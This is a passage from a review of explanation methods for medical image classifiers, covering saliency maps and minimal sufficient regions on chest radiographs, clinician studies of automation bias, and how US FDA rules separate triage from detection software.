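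Automated auditors have so far had similar help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a set of chest radiographs in which every pneumothorax appeared with a drain. The researchers told an automated auditor about this link, and the auditor then picked out suspicious features inside the network. Training the network not to rely on those features raised its accuracy on the worst-served group of patients to the ceiling.

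### Heat maps as a warning at a new hospital

A hospital that installs a classifier usually wants to know whether a particular label is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps reveal such errors in a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer. They trained both on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The labels covered 12 findings per radiograph at the NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford, so each network made 303,768 decisions.

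The networks ranked patients well at all three sites, but between 47% and 66% of their positive labels were wrong, depending on the network and site. A reliable warning would therefore have been useful.

They first checked whether Grad-CAM highlighted the disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. In the NIH radiographs, the transformer's highest point never fell on a pneumothorax. These results agree with earlier benchmarks that Chapagai and colleagues review. Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that heat maps locate findings less accurately than radiologists do, and Arun and colleagues (2021) and Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that several methods failed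 tests of robustness and repeatability.

A map can miss the disease and still be useful if it looks different when the label is wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. They compared enrichment with the classifier's confidence, which they measured by how far its score was from the threshold. In this table, an AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct positive label has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one:

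| DenseNet-121, positive labels | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| AUC of enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in AUC from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The last row compares a formula with and without enrichment. The formula was fitted to half of the NIH test patients and combines the confidence with a check of whether the network gave the same answer for a mirror image. Both versions were tested on other patients. The results rule out a gain from enrichment of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Confidence alone was modestly useful. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's positive labels were wrong, compared with 42% of the more confident half.

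The likely reason is that a confident false positive comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map also lies on the chest. For DenseNet-121, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. Its last layer divides the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the values of the map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to

100 × (score − a constant)

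The map is therefore the score spread over a grid. In practice, the location of the score on the map added very little information, though it could have added more.

Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. A map centred on a chest drain would score well, because much of the drain lies inside the chest region. The test therefore could not have exposed a classifier's reliance on drains, the fault that matters most for pneumothorax. It also included only 16 pneumothorax cases from Stanford and 18 from Hanoi.

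Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, report the opposite result for lung CT scans. In their three networks, the areas LIME highlighted were mostly inside the lungs when the network's label was correct and mostly outside them when it was wrong. But only a tenth of the 1,190 scans were kept for testing, and the networks were 94% to 99% accurate, so each made roughly two to seven errors, all on scans from one source. They also did not check whether the maps added any information beyond the networks' confidence, so Chapagai and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence.

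### Why a rule from one hospital can do harm at another

In the formula fitted to the NIH patients, enrichment had a small negative weight of −0.071, because labels whose maps lay more on the chest were slightly more often wrong in those patients. When Chapagai and colleagues fitted the formula to the Hanoi patients instead, the weight was +0.348. For these patients, the NIH formula therefore gave lower trust scores to labels that were more likely to be right, and it detected errors less well than the version without enrichment.

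An invented example shows how this can happen even if the classifier treats images in the same way at both hospitals. Suppose that maps for an enlarged heart lie almost wholly on the chest, while maps for lung nodules spill over onto the shoulders. Each hospital has 100 positive labels for each finding:

| | Wrong labels, enlarged heart | Wrong labels, nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 | 50 |
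| Hospital B | 40 | 60 |

Hospital A has time to recheck 100 labels. Its staff notice that labels are more often wrong when their maps fall on the chest, so they recheck those and find 60 errors, compared with about 55 if they had chosen at random. Hospital B copies the rule, rechecks its 100 labels for an enlarged heart and finds 40 errors, compared with about 50 at random. Without knowing the true diagnoses, Hospital B's staff cannot discover that the rule does worse than random selection.

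The maps only show which finding an image was labelled with, so they don't help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones within either finding. The reliability of each finding's labels also differs between hospitals. Labels for an enlarged heart could be more reliable at hospital B just because more of its patients have one.

Chapagai and colleagues think much of the real reversal arose in this way. When they analysed findings separately, enrichment was barely better than chance at both sites, with a median AUC of 0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi. Label quality may also have contributed. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, but software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent errors in the NIH data may be real disease that the labels missed. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM, so the choice of heat map does not explain the reversal.

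The NIH link was weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. The AUC of enrichment there had a confidence interval of 0.468 to 0.502, which includes 0.5, so its direction may partly be chance. A hospital that buys the finished formula still faces a risk, because a weight fitted to such a weak link can easily have the wrong sign elsewhere.

Refitting the formula on local cases didn't solve the problem. In Hanoi it raised the AUC for positive labels by 0.009, with an interval that included zero. It helped more with missed findings, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. Chapagai and colleagues would still use local cases to reset the thresholds first. With its NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford patients well.

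### Which findings should apply to minimal regions

A minimal region is part of the image, so it cannot expose a classifier's reliance on a cue that the image lacks. In a radiograph without a drain, the region may lie convincingly on the pleural line, although the classifier would have used a drain if there had been one. An auditor who examines only untreated patients will therefore find nothing wrong.

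People also have to recognise what a region contains, which is harder when the region is small. Four people labelled Carter and colleagues' fragments of photographs only slightly more accurately than chance. A few pixels from the edge of a drain might look much like a few from the edge of a lung.

Minimal regions probably raise far fewer of these false alarms. A gradient map can highlight a tag because it has sharp edges, but a region on the tag is necessary only if hiding it changes the label. In Adebayo and colleagues' networks without the fault, adding the tag to other images rarely changed the label, so the tag alone should rarely be sufficient. ReX, for example, mostly left out black patches that did not affect the label. False alarms could still occur if the fill used to hide pixels is unsuitable or the search leaves unneeded pixels in the region.

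Minimal regions should do well at finding strong planted cues, because a tag that changes the label on more than 85% of other images would probably also be enough to determine the label on a plain background. The existing planted tests are therefore too easy for minimal regions. The difficult cases are classifiers that use a drain together with the lung, or that can use either one.

A rule based on the region's location could fail at a new hospital for the same reason as one based on a heat map. The location depends on the finding, and hospitals see different mixes of findings. A confident false positive should also have a sufficient region, located on whatever resembles the disease.

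However, the search for a minimal region runs the classifier on many altered images, so its results could contain information that Grad-CAM lacks, such as the size of the region, how many separate regions there are and whether they persist when the fill changes. Carter and colleagues found smaller regions for wrong labels on ordinary photographs, even though the networks were less confident in those labels. But size may often give the same information as confidence. When a score is far above the threshold, more of the image can be hidden before the label disappears, so confident labels will tend to have smaller regions. Any test would have to measure what information size adds to confidence.

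### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether minimal regions expose a medical classifier that relies on a spurious cue. Such an experiment could use real chest drains and have five steps:

1. **Train classifiers with different degrees of dependence.** In the training data, the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain could range from the same as in other patients to 100%. Some classifiers should have a different cue, such as a corner letter or one scanner's noise, and some should have none.
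2. **Measure the dependence directly.** Researchers would add drains to radiographs and paint them out, leave the lungs unchanged and count how many labels change. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains why this step matters: a network can encode a cue internally without using it for its predictions.
3. **Find several kinds of region.** These should include one sufficient region, as many sufficient regions as possible, a necessary region and a complete region of the kind that Kelly and colleagues use, each with several fills. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) already has a search that keeps several promising combinations of segments at once and collects as many sufficient sets as it can find.
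4. **Ask people to find the fault.** Radiologists and engineers would each receive regions, heat maps or only the labels, without knowing which classifiers are faulty. The researchers would tell half of them about the possible cue.
5. **Count both kinds of mistake.** The main results would be the share of faulty classifiers that people catch and the share of sound ones that they wrongly reject, for a fixed number of radiographs.

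Comparing one sufficient region with many would be especially informative, because a single region can leave out the drain. If people caught far more faulty classifiers when shown many regions, tools that return only one would be unsuitable for audits.

A second experiment could repeat Chapagai and colleagues' study with minimal regions in place of heat maps, to test whether the regions can warn that an individual label may be wrong. It would check whether the location, size and number of regions add anything to confidence, first for each finding separately and then at hospitals whose data were not used to fit the formula. It would also need more pneumothorax cases from outside hospitals and a record of which patients had drains.

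Computing time is not a serious obstacle. DenseNet-121 assigned 21,502 positive labels across the three sites. At about 6 seconds each, ReX could find one region for every label in about 36 hours on a single machine. Repeating the search with four fills and two random starts per fill would take about 12 days. Chapagai and colleagues have released their code and the trained DenseNet-121, and other researchers can get access to the radiographs.

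## Studies of clinicians who are shown explanations

An explanation can change a diagnosis even if it doesn't show whether the classifier's label is right, because a doctor may trust a label more when it comes with a picture. Researchers study this by giving clinicians some wrong labels and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. Their main concern is automation bias, which *Automation Bias in Mammography* defines as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems.

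In that experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Because the system was simulated, these figures show that the tendency can be strong but not how often it causes errors in practice.

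### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong place

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

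Of the nine cases, two came without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the AI predictions. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

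Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| AI prediction | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little, but even the top of that range is well short of the full loss. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted diagnoses that patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the heat maps were meant to be obvious, since they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and was surprised that they did not alert clinicians.

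This weighs against using minimal regions to check a single prediction. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to realise that bones can't show pneumonia, conclude that the model is using something else, and set its prediction aside. A minimal region on a chest drain would require the same steps. The region's sharp edges might make the drain easier to recognise than a blurred patch of colour would, but nobody has tested this.

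The study was an online survey of young participants, with a median age of 34. They were not radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better.

### A box on the radiograph or a typical example

A 2022 experiment led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University involved 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Each doctor was randomly assigned to see one of two kinds of explanation. *Local* explanations were labelled boxes around the important part of the radiograph, while *global* explanations showed a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

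| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes had a statistically significant benefit when the advice was correct and a small, statistically insignificant disadvantage when it was wrong. Doctors also spent about four seconds less on advice that came with a box. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than a label alone.

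The researchers also measured simple trust, their term for reliance without verification. They divided how closely a doctor's final diagnosis matched the advice by the seconds the doctor spent considering it. Boxes produced more simple trust than typical examples did, by nearly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. However, the measure rises whenever doctors decide faster, and a box may take less time to read than a second radiograph. The accuracy results give only weak evidence that boxes made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice.

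Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. For these patients, doctors made the correct diagnosis 297 times out of 313 when the advice was pneumothorax, but only 26 times out of 115 when it was pneumonia. The kind of explanation made little difference to this drop, which occurred even though the doctors had opened the radiograph before they saw the advice.

The boxes were more precise when the system reported high confidence. Doctors who weren't radiologists made better diagnoses when correct advice came with a box than when it came with a typical example, but only in these high-confidence cases. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the more precise box from the effect of the higher reported confidence. A tool that shows minimal regions could likewise give doctors a small, sharp region and a high confidence score even when the label is wrong.

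*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared AI advice with and without a mark on the radiograph. The marks helped doctors who were not experts at the task. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether marks also make wrong advice more convincing.

### Mammograms, with and without heat maps

The most encouraging result comes from a more recent experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps. Without telling the readers, they shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more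 persuasive* gives the share of these altered cases in which the AI misled the reader:

| When the reader saw the recommendation | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heat maps were associated with about half as many of these errors. The benefit was largest for the least experienced readers, whose rate of such errors fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the recommendation first.

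Heat maps may help less than this with real mistakes, for two reasons. The readers used the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation but not the network, so the heat map probably still reflected the original recommendation and could contradict the altered one. When a network makes its own mistake, the same calculation produces both the wrong label and the map, so the two are more likely to agree.

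The sample was also small, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, a far higher share than in screening. The researchers present the study as evidence that the bias exists and can change, not as an estimate of how common it is.

A larger experiment found no such benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. People had designed those explanations by hand, so this test did not use a real network's maps either, but it deserves more weight than a study of six readers because it was larger.

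#### Does it help to read the image first?

AuntMinnieEurope suggests that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read the image and record their impression before seeing the AI's output. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) used this order with six intensive care doctors, who recorded a diagnosis for each radiograph before seeing the heat map.

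The Milan figures give little evidence that having readers decide before they see the AI's output protects them by itself. The AI misled readers in 33.9% of the altered cases when they had already decided, almost the same as the 36.1% when they had not. A hospital could still use the record of independent first readings to monitor how often the AI changed a correct diagnosis.

### The wider record

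Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Clinicians usually liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

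Several of the better studies found that adding a heat map contributed little or made decisions worse:

- **Brain tumours.** In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the predictions came with heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that clinicians changed because of an explanation were wrong.
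- **Breast cancer.** Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations, including maps of where the tumour was. More detail lowered their diagnostic accuracy and had no significant effect on their trust.
- **COVID-19.** Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real patient care. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

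The review is more positive about explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or an altered image that would receive a different label. But its strongest evidence for them is a study of 118 people who were not medical experts. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, by contrast, correct advice led to better diagnoses when it was explained with boxes than with typical examples.

One of the more promising ideas is to show clinicians explanations both for and against a diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues tried this with ten clinicians, whose accuracy improved. A tool for minimal regions could also display pixels that count against the label, such as those of the skin fold in the invented radiograph.

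*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists diagnosed cases with advice from a large language model, explained in different formats. They made the best diagnoses when the explanation was step-by-step reasoning. Doctors are used to lists of possible diagnoses, but this format made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

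#### Minimal regions remain untested with clinicians

None of the 33 explanation methods that Ud Din and colleagues list searches for a minimal region. Anchors, which appears in one study, comes closest because it looks for conditions that are enough to keep a prediction. Their literature search ended in November 2025. In later work on minimal regions, Suhail and colleagues did not ask clinicians to use Med-CAM, and Kelly and colleagues leave the usefulness of their altered images to future research.

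The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment are the best available stand-in for minimal regions because they were also areas with sharp edges. But radiologists drew the boxes around what they considered important. A minimal region could instead lie on a drain, or cover a fragment too small to recognise.

A proper test of minimal regions would show some clinicians only the classifier's label and others the label with a region found by an actual search. It would include the classifier's own mistakes rather than recommendations that researchers had altered. Researchers should also ask the clinicians to outline the disease and should track their eye movements as they read the images, because a small region could mislead them in ways that the final diagnosis doesn't reveal.

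### How a small, sharp region can mislead

#### Taking the region for the outline of the disease

The size of a sufficient region measures how little of the image is enough for the classifier's decision, so the region can shrink while the disease gets worse. Suppose a classifier reports "pneumothorax" when the score reaches 5 points. In the first scan, a faint pleural line 10 centimetres long contributes half a point per centimetre, so the region has to include the whole line. Two days later, the lung has collapsed further. The line is now 20 centimetres long and clearer, and it contributes one point per centimetre, so any 5 centimetres of it will do. A doctor who compared the two regions might think that the patient was recovering, because the second is half as long.

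Complete regions can mislead in the opposite direction, since Kelly and Chockler found that they often covered about half of an ordinary photograph. The experiments with clinicians described above mostly measured diagnoses and trust, so they do not show how often doctors would make either mistake.

#### Taking a region on the lesion as proof

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that an explanation that looks right but does not reflect what the model did is especially dangerous, because nobody can spot the error by looking. A minimal region avoids part of this problem, because rerunning the classifier on it shows whether it still gets the same label. But a region can pass that test and look right to a doctor even when the diagnosis is wrong.

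Suppose a classifier gives 200 positive labels, of which 100 are right. The minimal region lies on the lung for 95 of the right labels and 90 of the wrong ones. A doctor who trusts only labels with a region on the lung will accept 185 labels, of which 51% are right, compared with 50% of all the positive labels. A region outside the lung is more informative, since only 5 of those 15 labels are right, but it is rare.

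The invented figures are plausible. When Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network, its heat maps were concentrated on the chest for more than 97% of positive labels, but about half or more of those labels were wrong at every site.

Clinicians seem to trust a diagnosis slightly more when the AI's reasons overlap with their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports a correlation of just 0.087 between overlap and trust, measured only in cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis.

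*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that an explanation reveals a cause when it only reflects a correlation. The terms used for minimal regions may make this mistake more likely. The theory behind ReX calls its regions causal explanations, which is accurate in the sense that the pixels cause the classifier's label. But a busy doctor could easily take the phrase to mean that the classifier has found the cause of the patient's symptoms.

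#### Searching the rest of the image less

The eye-tracking study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) provides direct evidence that AI changes where doctors look. The participants were ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

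AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI falsely reassured them. This corresponds to finding 10 of the 14 cancers the AI missed when reading without it, and between 5 and 6 when reading with it. The readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane concludes that their visual search itself narrowed. The article also mentions a study published a week later in which AI helped general radiologists detect more cancers, so the overall effect of AI depends partly on how often it is wrong.

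The eye-tracking study concerned wrong AI suggestions, not minimal regions, but a small region could similarly affect how radiologists look at the rest of the image. Radiologists can miss even large objects when concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it.

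The *Viewpoint* suggests that AI could reduce this kind of error by highlighting every abnormality in an image. A tool that returns one minimal region can leave abnormalities unmarked. If either of two areas of fluid is enough for the classifier to report "pleural effusion", the tool can correctly display only one. A doctor should therefore treat the unmarked part of the image as unexamined, not as normal.

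### The "false hope" argument

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on explanations for individual patients. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the classifier used them for. On a radiograph labelled "pneumonia", the highlighted area might contain a cloudy patch of lung, part of the heart's edge and several blood vessels. Doctors tend to assume that the classifier used whatever they would have used themselves. The explanation may also be wrong in a particular case, and the doctor usually has no way to find out.

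They conclude that an explanation can't justify trusting a single decision, and that thorough testing on patients from inside and outside the original hospital is a better basis for trust. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a debate over whether explaining a high-stakes model after it has reached its conclusion is a category error. Critics who believe it is prefer models that people can understand by design. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) adds that many explanation methods are unstable and risk creating further uncertainty.

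Minimal regions address only part of this argument. Anyone can test a minimal region against the classifier, so a doctor does not have to take it on trust. A small region also contains fewer features that the classifier might have used than a large patch of colour does. But one area can still contain several kinds of evidence, as the optic disc did in the glaucoma experiment. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) found a related limit in a study of cancer-staging software, where one type of explanation helped readers verify individual lesions but did not let them check how the software had worked out the stage.

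Testing has gaps too, but they don't make explanations reliable. A doctor can't tell from a classifier's average accuracy whether it is right about a particular patient, and the average can hide faults. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, found that a pneumothorax classifier was weaker on untreated cases. These gaps are a good reason to test classifiers separately on important groups of patients.

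*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so they can evaluate it and discuss it with patients. The goal is reasonable, but the article calls existing approaches somewhat unsatisfactory.

Doctors could also use explanations only to reject labels, never to confirm them. In the example of the 200 labels, a region outside the lung was a useful warning. However, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment received such warnings and mostly failed to act on them. Training might help, since many of them may never have learned what a misplaced heat map means.

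The argument is much weaker when applied to auditing a model, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can be useful for this. An auditor who sees a minimal region fall on a chest drain can paint out the drain, run the classifier again and repeat the test on hundreds of other patients before drawing a conclusion. A doctor with one patient waiting rarely has the time or access for this. Doctors can still help the auditor by reporting regions that repeatedly fall on tubes, letters or bones, and they can do this without deciding from any one region whether a patient's label is right.

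## Approved products, permitted uses and misuse

Some commercial products give a doctor only a label, while others also mark a place on the image. US law puts the two in different categories and requires different tests for each. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most such products onto the market through 510(k) clearance, in which it decides whether a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer's application includes a public summary, which usually describes what the product displays and how the company tested it.

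### Triage software and detection software

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines three relevant categories:

- **Triage software** (21 CFR 892.2080) notifies clinicians that an image may need urgent review. It must not point to any particular place in the image, whether by marking, highlighting or other means. The manufacturer has to show that the triage works, for example that doctors review urgent images sooner.
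- **Detection software** (892.2070) marks parts of an image that may be abnormal, but does not recommend a diagnosis. The manufacturer has to show that readers perform better with it.
- **Detection and diagnosis software** (892.2090) gives the presence, location and characteristics of a finding. The manufacturer has to show that readers improve, and also has to test the accuracy of any location the software displays.

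An FDA product definition also limits the information triage software provides from its image analysis to triage and notification. None of the three categories mentions explanations of a classifier's decision. A product's category depends on what it shows the doctor and for what use, not on how it calculates the display.

### What appears beside the label

| Product | Images | Category | What the doctor sees |
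|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage | chest radiographs | triage | "flag" or a blank |
| BriefCase-Triage CARE | chest and abdominal CT | triage | a flag and unmarked preview slices |
| CuraRad-ICH | head CT | triage | a result for the whole scan |
| ChestView US | chest radiographs | detection | labelled boxes |
| Critical Care Suite, 2023 version | chest radiographs | detection and diagnosis | a flag, an overlay and a confidence display |

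Lunit's product is designed to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA summaries, gives the product's AUC for pneumothorax as 0.963 on 954 radiographs. This AUC measures how well the product classifies whole images, so it doesn't show whether the product can locate a pneumothorax within an image. Lunit states that the product is not intended to direct attention to specific parts of an image. The maker of CuraRad-ICH, which is designed to detect bleeding in the head, states the same restriction in the summary on Innolitics.

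BriefCase-Triage CARE, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, checks scans for pneumothorax and three other conditions. For each suspected finding, it selects a key slice of the scan and can show it as a compressed, low-quality preview. The caption reads "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only", and clinicians are responsible for opening the full images. The preview has no marks on it, but the choice of slice suggests roughly how high in the body the suspected finding is. A doctor in a hurry could infer the finding's location from it.

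Other triage products have similar limits. The preview in an earlier BriefCase product for chest radiographs does not mark the findings, according to Innolitics, and the FDA permits using the preview for notification but not for diagnosis. The same rule applies to the previews in Rapid ICH, a head CT product also summarized on Innolitics.

Gleamer's ChestView US software draws boxes around suspicious areas, according to the company's summary released by the FDA (2025). A box is solid if the software's confidence is above a strict threshold, and dotted if it is above only a more lenient one. The software catches 82.9% of nodule cases at the lenient threshold but 48.2% at the strict one, so about two-fifths of the cases it catches get only a dotted box. One of its four labels, "pleural space abnormality", covers both pneumothorax and effusion, so the doctor must work out which one a box refers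 to.

Gleamer tested the software alone on 3,884 cases and then had radiologists and emergency physicians read 240 cases with and without it. For pleural abnormalities, the boxes and labels together raised the AUC by 0.127 for emergency physicians and 0.034 for radiologists. The accuracy figures for the software alone apply to whole examinations, so they do not measure how often a box was in the right place.

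Qure.ai's qXR-Detect also uses boxes, as a photograph in Imaging Technology News (2026) shows. According to the summary on Innolitics, AUC rose slightly in a test with 18 readers and 301 cases, from 0.847 to 0.872. A second score, which also depends on whether readers mark the right place, rose from 0.689 to 0.751.

The boxes in both products are detection outputs. The manufacturers present them as places where disease may be, not as sufficient regions, and have tested whether they help readers.

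### What GE had to test when it added an overlay

GE's Critical Care Suite has been in both categories. The original version was triage software. Its classifier decided whether a chest radiograph showed a pneumothorax, and the software then notified the hospital's image system, according to the summary on Innolitics. In May 2023 the FDA cleared a version that also places an overlay on the suspected pneumothorax and shows the algorithm's confidence. GE had to seek clearance for this version as detection and diagnosis software, and its summary, also on Innolitics, includes tests of the overlay.

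Three radiologists set the reference standard for 804 images from two North American sites. The software caught 84.3% of the pneumothoraces, including 96.3% of the large ones and 75.0% of the small ones. GE then assessed the overlay on the cases that the software had caught:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least partial agreement on which zones of the lung were affected | 98.1% |
| Full agreement on the zones | 67.8% |
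| Average Dice coefficient | 0.705 |

The zones were the top, side and bottom of the lung. In nearly a third of these cases, the overlay therefore left out an affected zone or included an unaffected one. The Dice coefficient counts the shared area twice, so in an image with a coefficient of 0.705, the shared area is only 54% of the two areas combined. GE overstates the overlap by interpreting the coefficient as meaning that 70.5% of the two areas overlap.

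Ten readers also interpreted 400 of the images with and without the software. With it, their average AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.913, and they had fewer false alarms and fewer misses. Nearly all the improvement came from readers who were not radiologists, whose AUC rose by 17.5 percentage points. The radiologists' gain of 2.4 points was not statistically significant. Readers saw either no AI output or the complete display, so the study cannot show how much the overlay contributed.

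These tests don't show whether the classifier relies on chest drains. The regulations require enough test cases from important subgroups, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders", and a drain fits that description. But GE's public summary reports results only by pneumothorax size and reader type, not by whether the patient had a drain. A hospital would have to ask GE for those figures or measure them on its own patients.

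### How an explanation becomes a detection claim

Suppose a hospital has triage software that only flags radiographs, and the vendor adds a minimal sufficient region to explain each flag. One patient has a pneumothorax along the top and side of the lung, but the region is a small patch at the top. An emergency physician mistakes the patch for the whole pneumothorax, concludes that the pneumothorax is small and decides against a drain.

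The region may correctly explain the classifier's decision, but the physician has used it to judge where the disease is and how far it extends, and nobody has tested it for either purpose.

A correct region could score poorly as a detection output on GE's measures. If the patch lies wholly inside the pneumothorax and covers a tenth of it, its Dice coefficient is 0.18, compared with an average of 0.705 for GE's overlay. The patch agrees with the reference on one zone of the lung but misses the other.

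The vendor could not easily avoid new tests by calling the region an explanation. The definition of triage software excludes software that highlights a location and makes no exception for explanations. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however explainable it is.

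A hospital would struggle to add the region without the vendor's help. Lunit's product takes about 20 seconds to process a radiograph for pneumothorax. ReX needs only the classifier's labels, but a search can take about 2,100 runs. At 20 seconds each, that would take roughly 12 hours per radiograph. The vendor can run the classifier directly and much faster, so it is more likely to add such a display, and it would have to justify the display to the FDA.

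### Evidence from products in use

The FDA's 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, is about triage software that flags brain scans with a suspected blockage of a large artery, a common cause of stroke. The agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know what the software was for. It warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, injury and death.

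In the letter, the FDA reminds providers that a scan without a flag may still contain a blockage, and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain. A doctor who assumes that the area outside a minimal region is healthy would make a similar mistake. The letter is good evidence of confusion about permitted use, although the FDA does not give the number of incidents. It does not mention highlighted areas, so it is only indirect evidence of how doctors would treat a minimal region.

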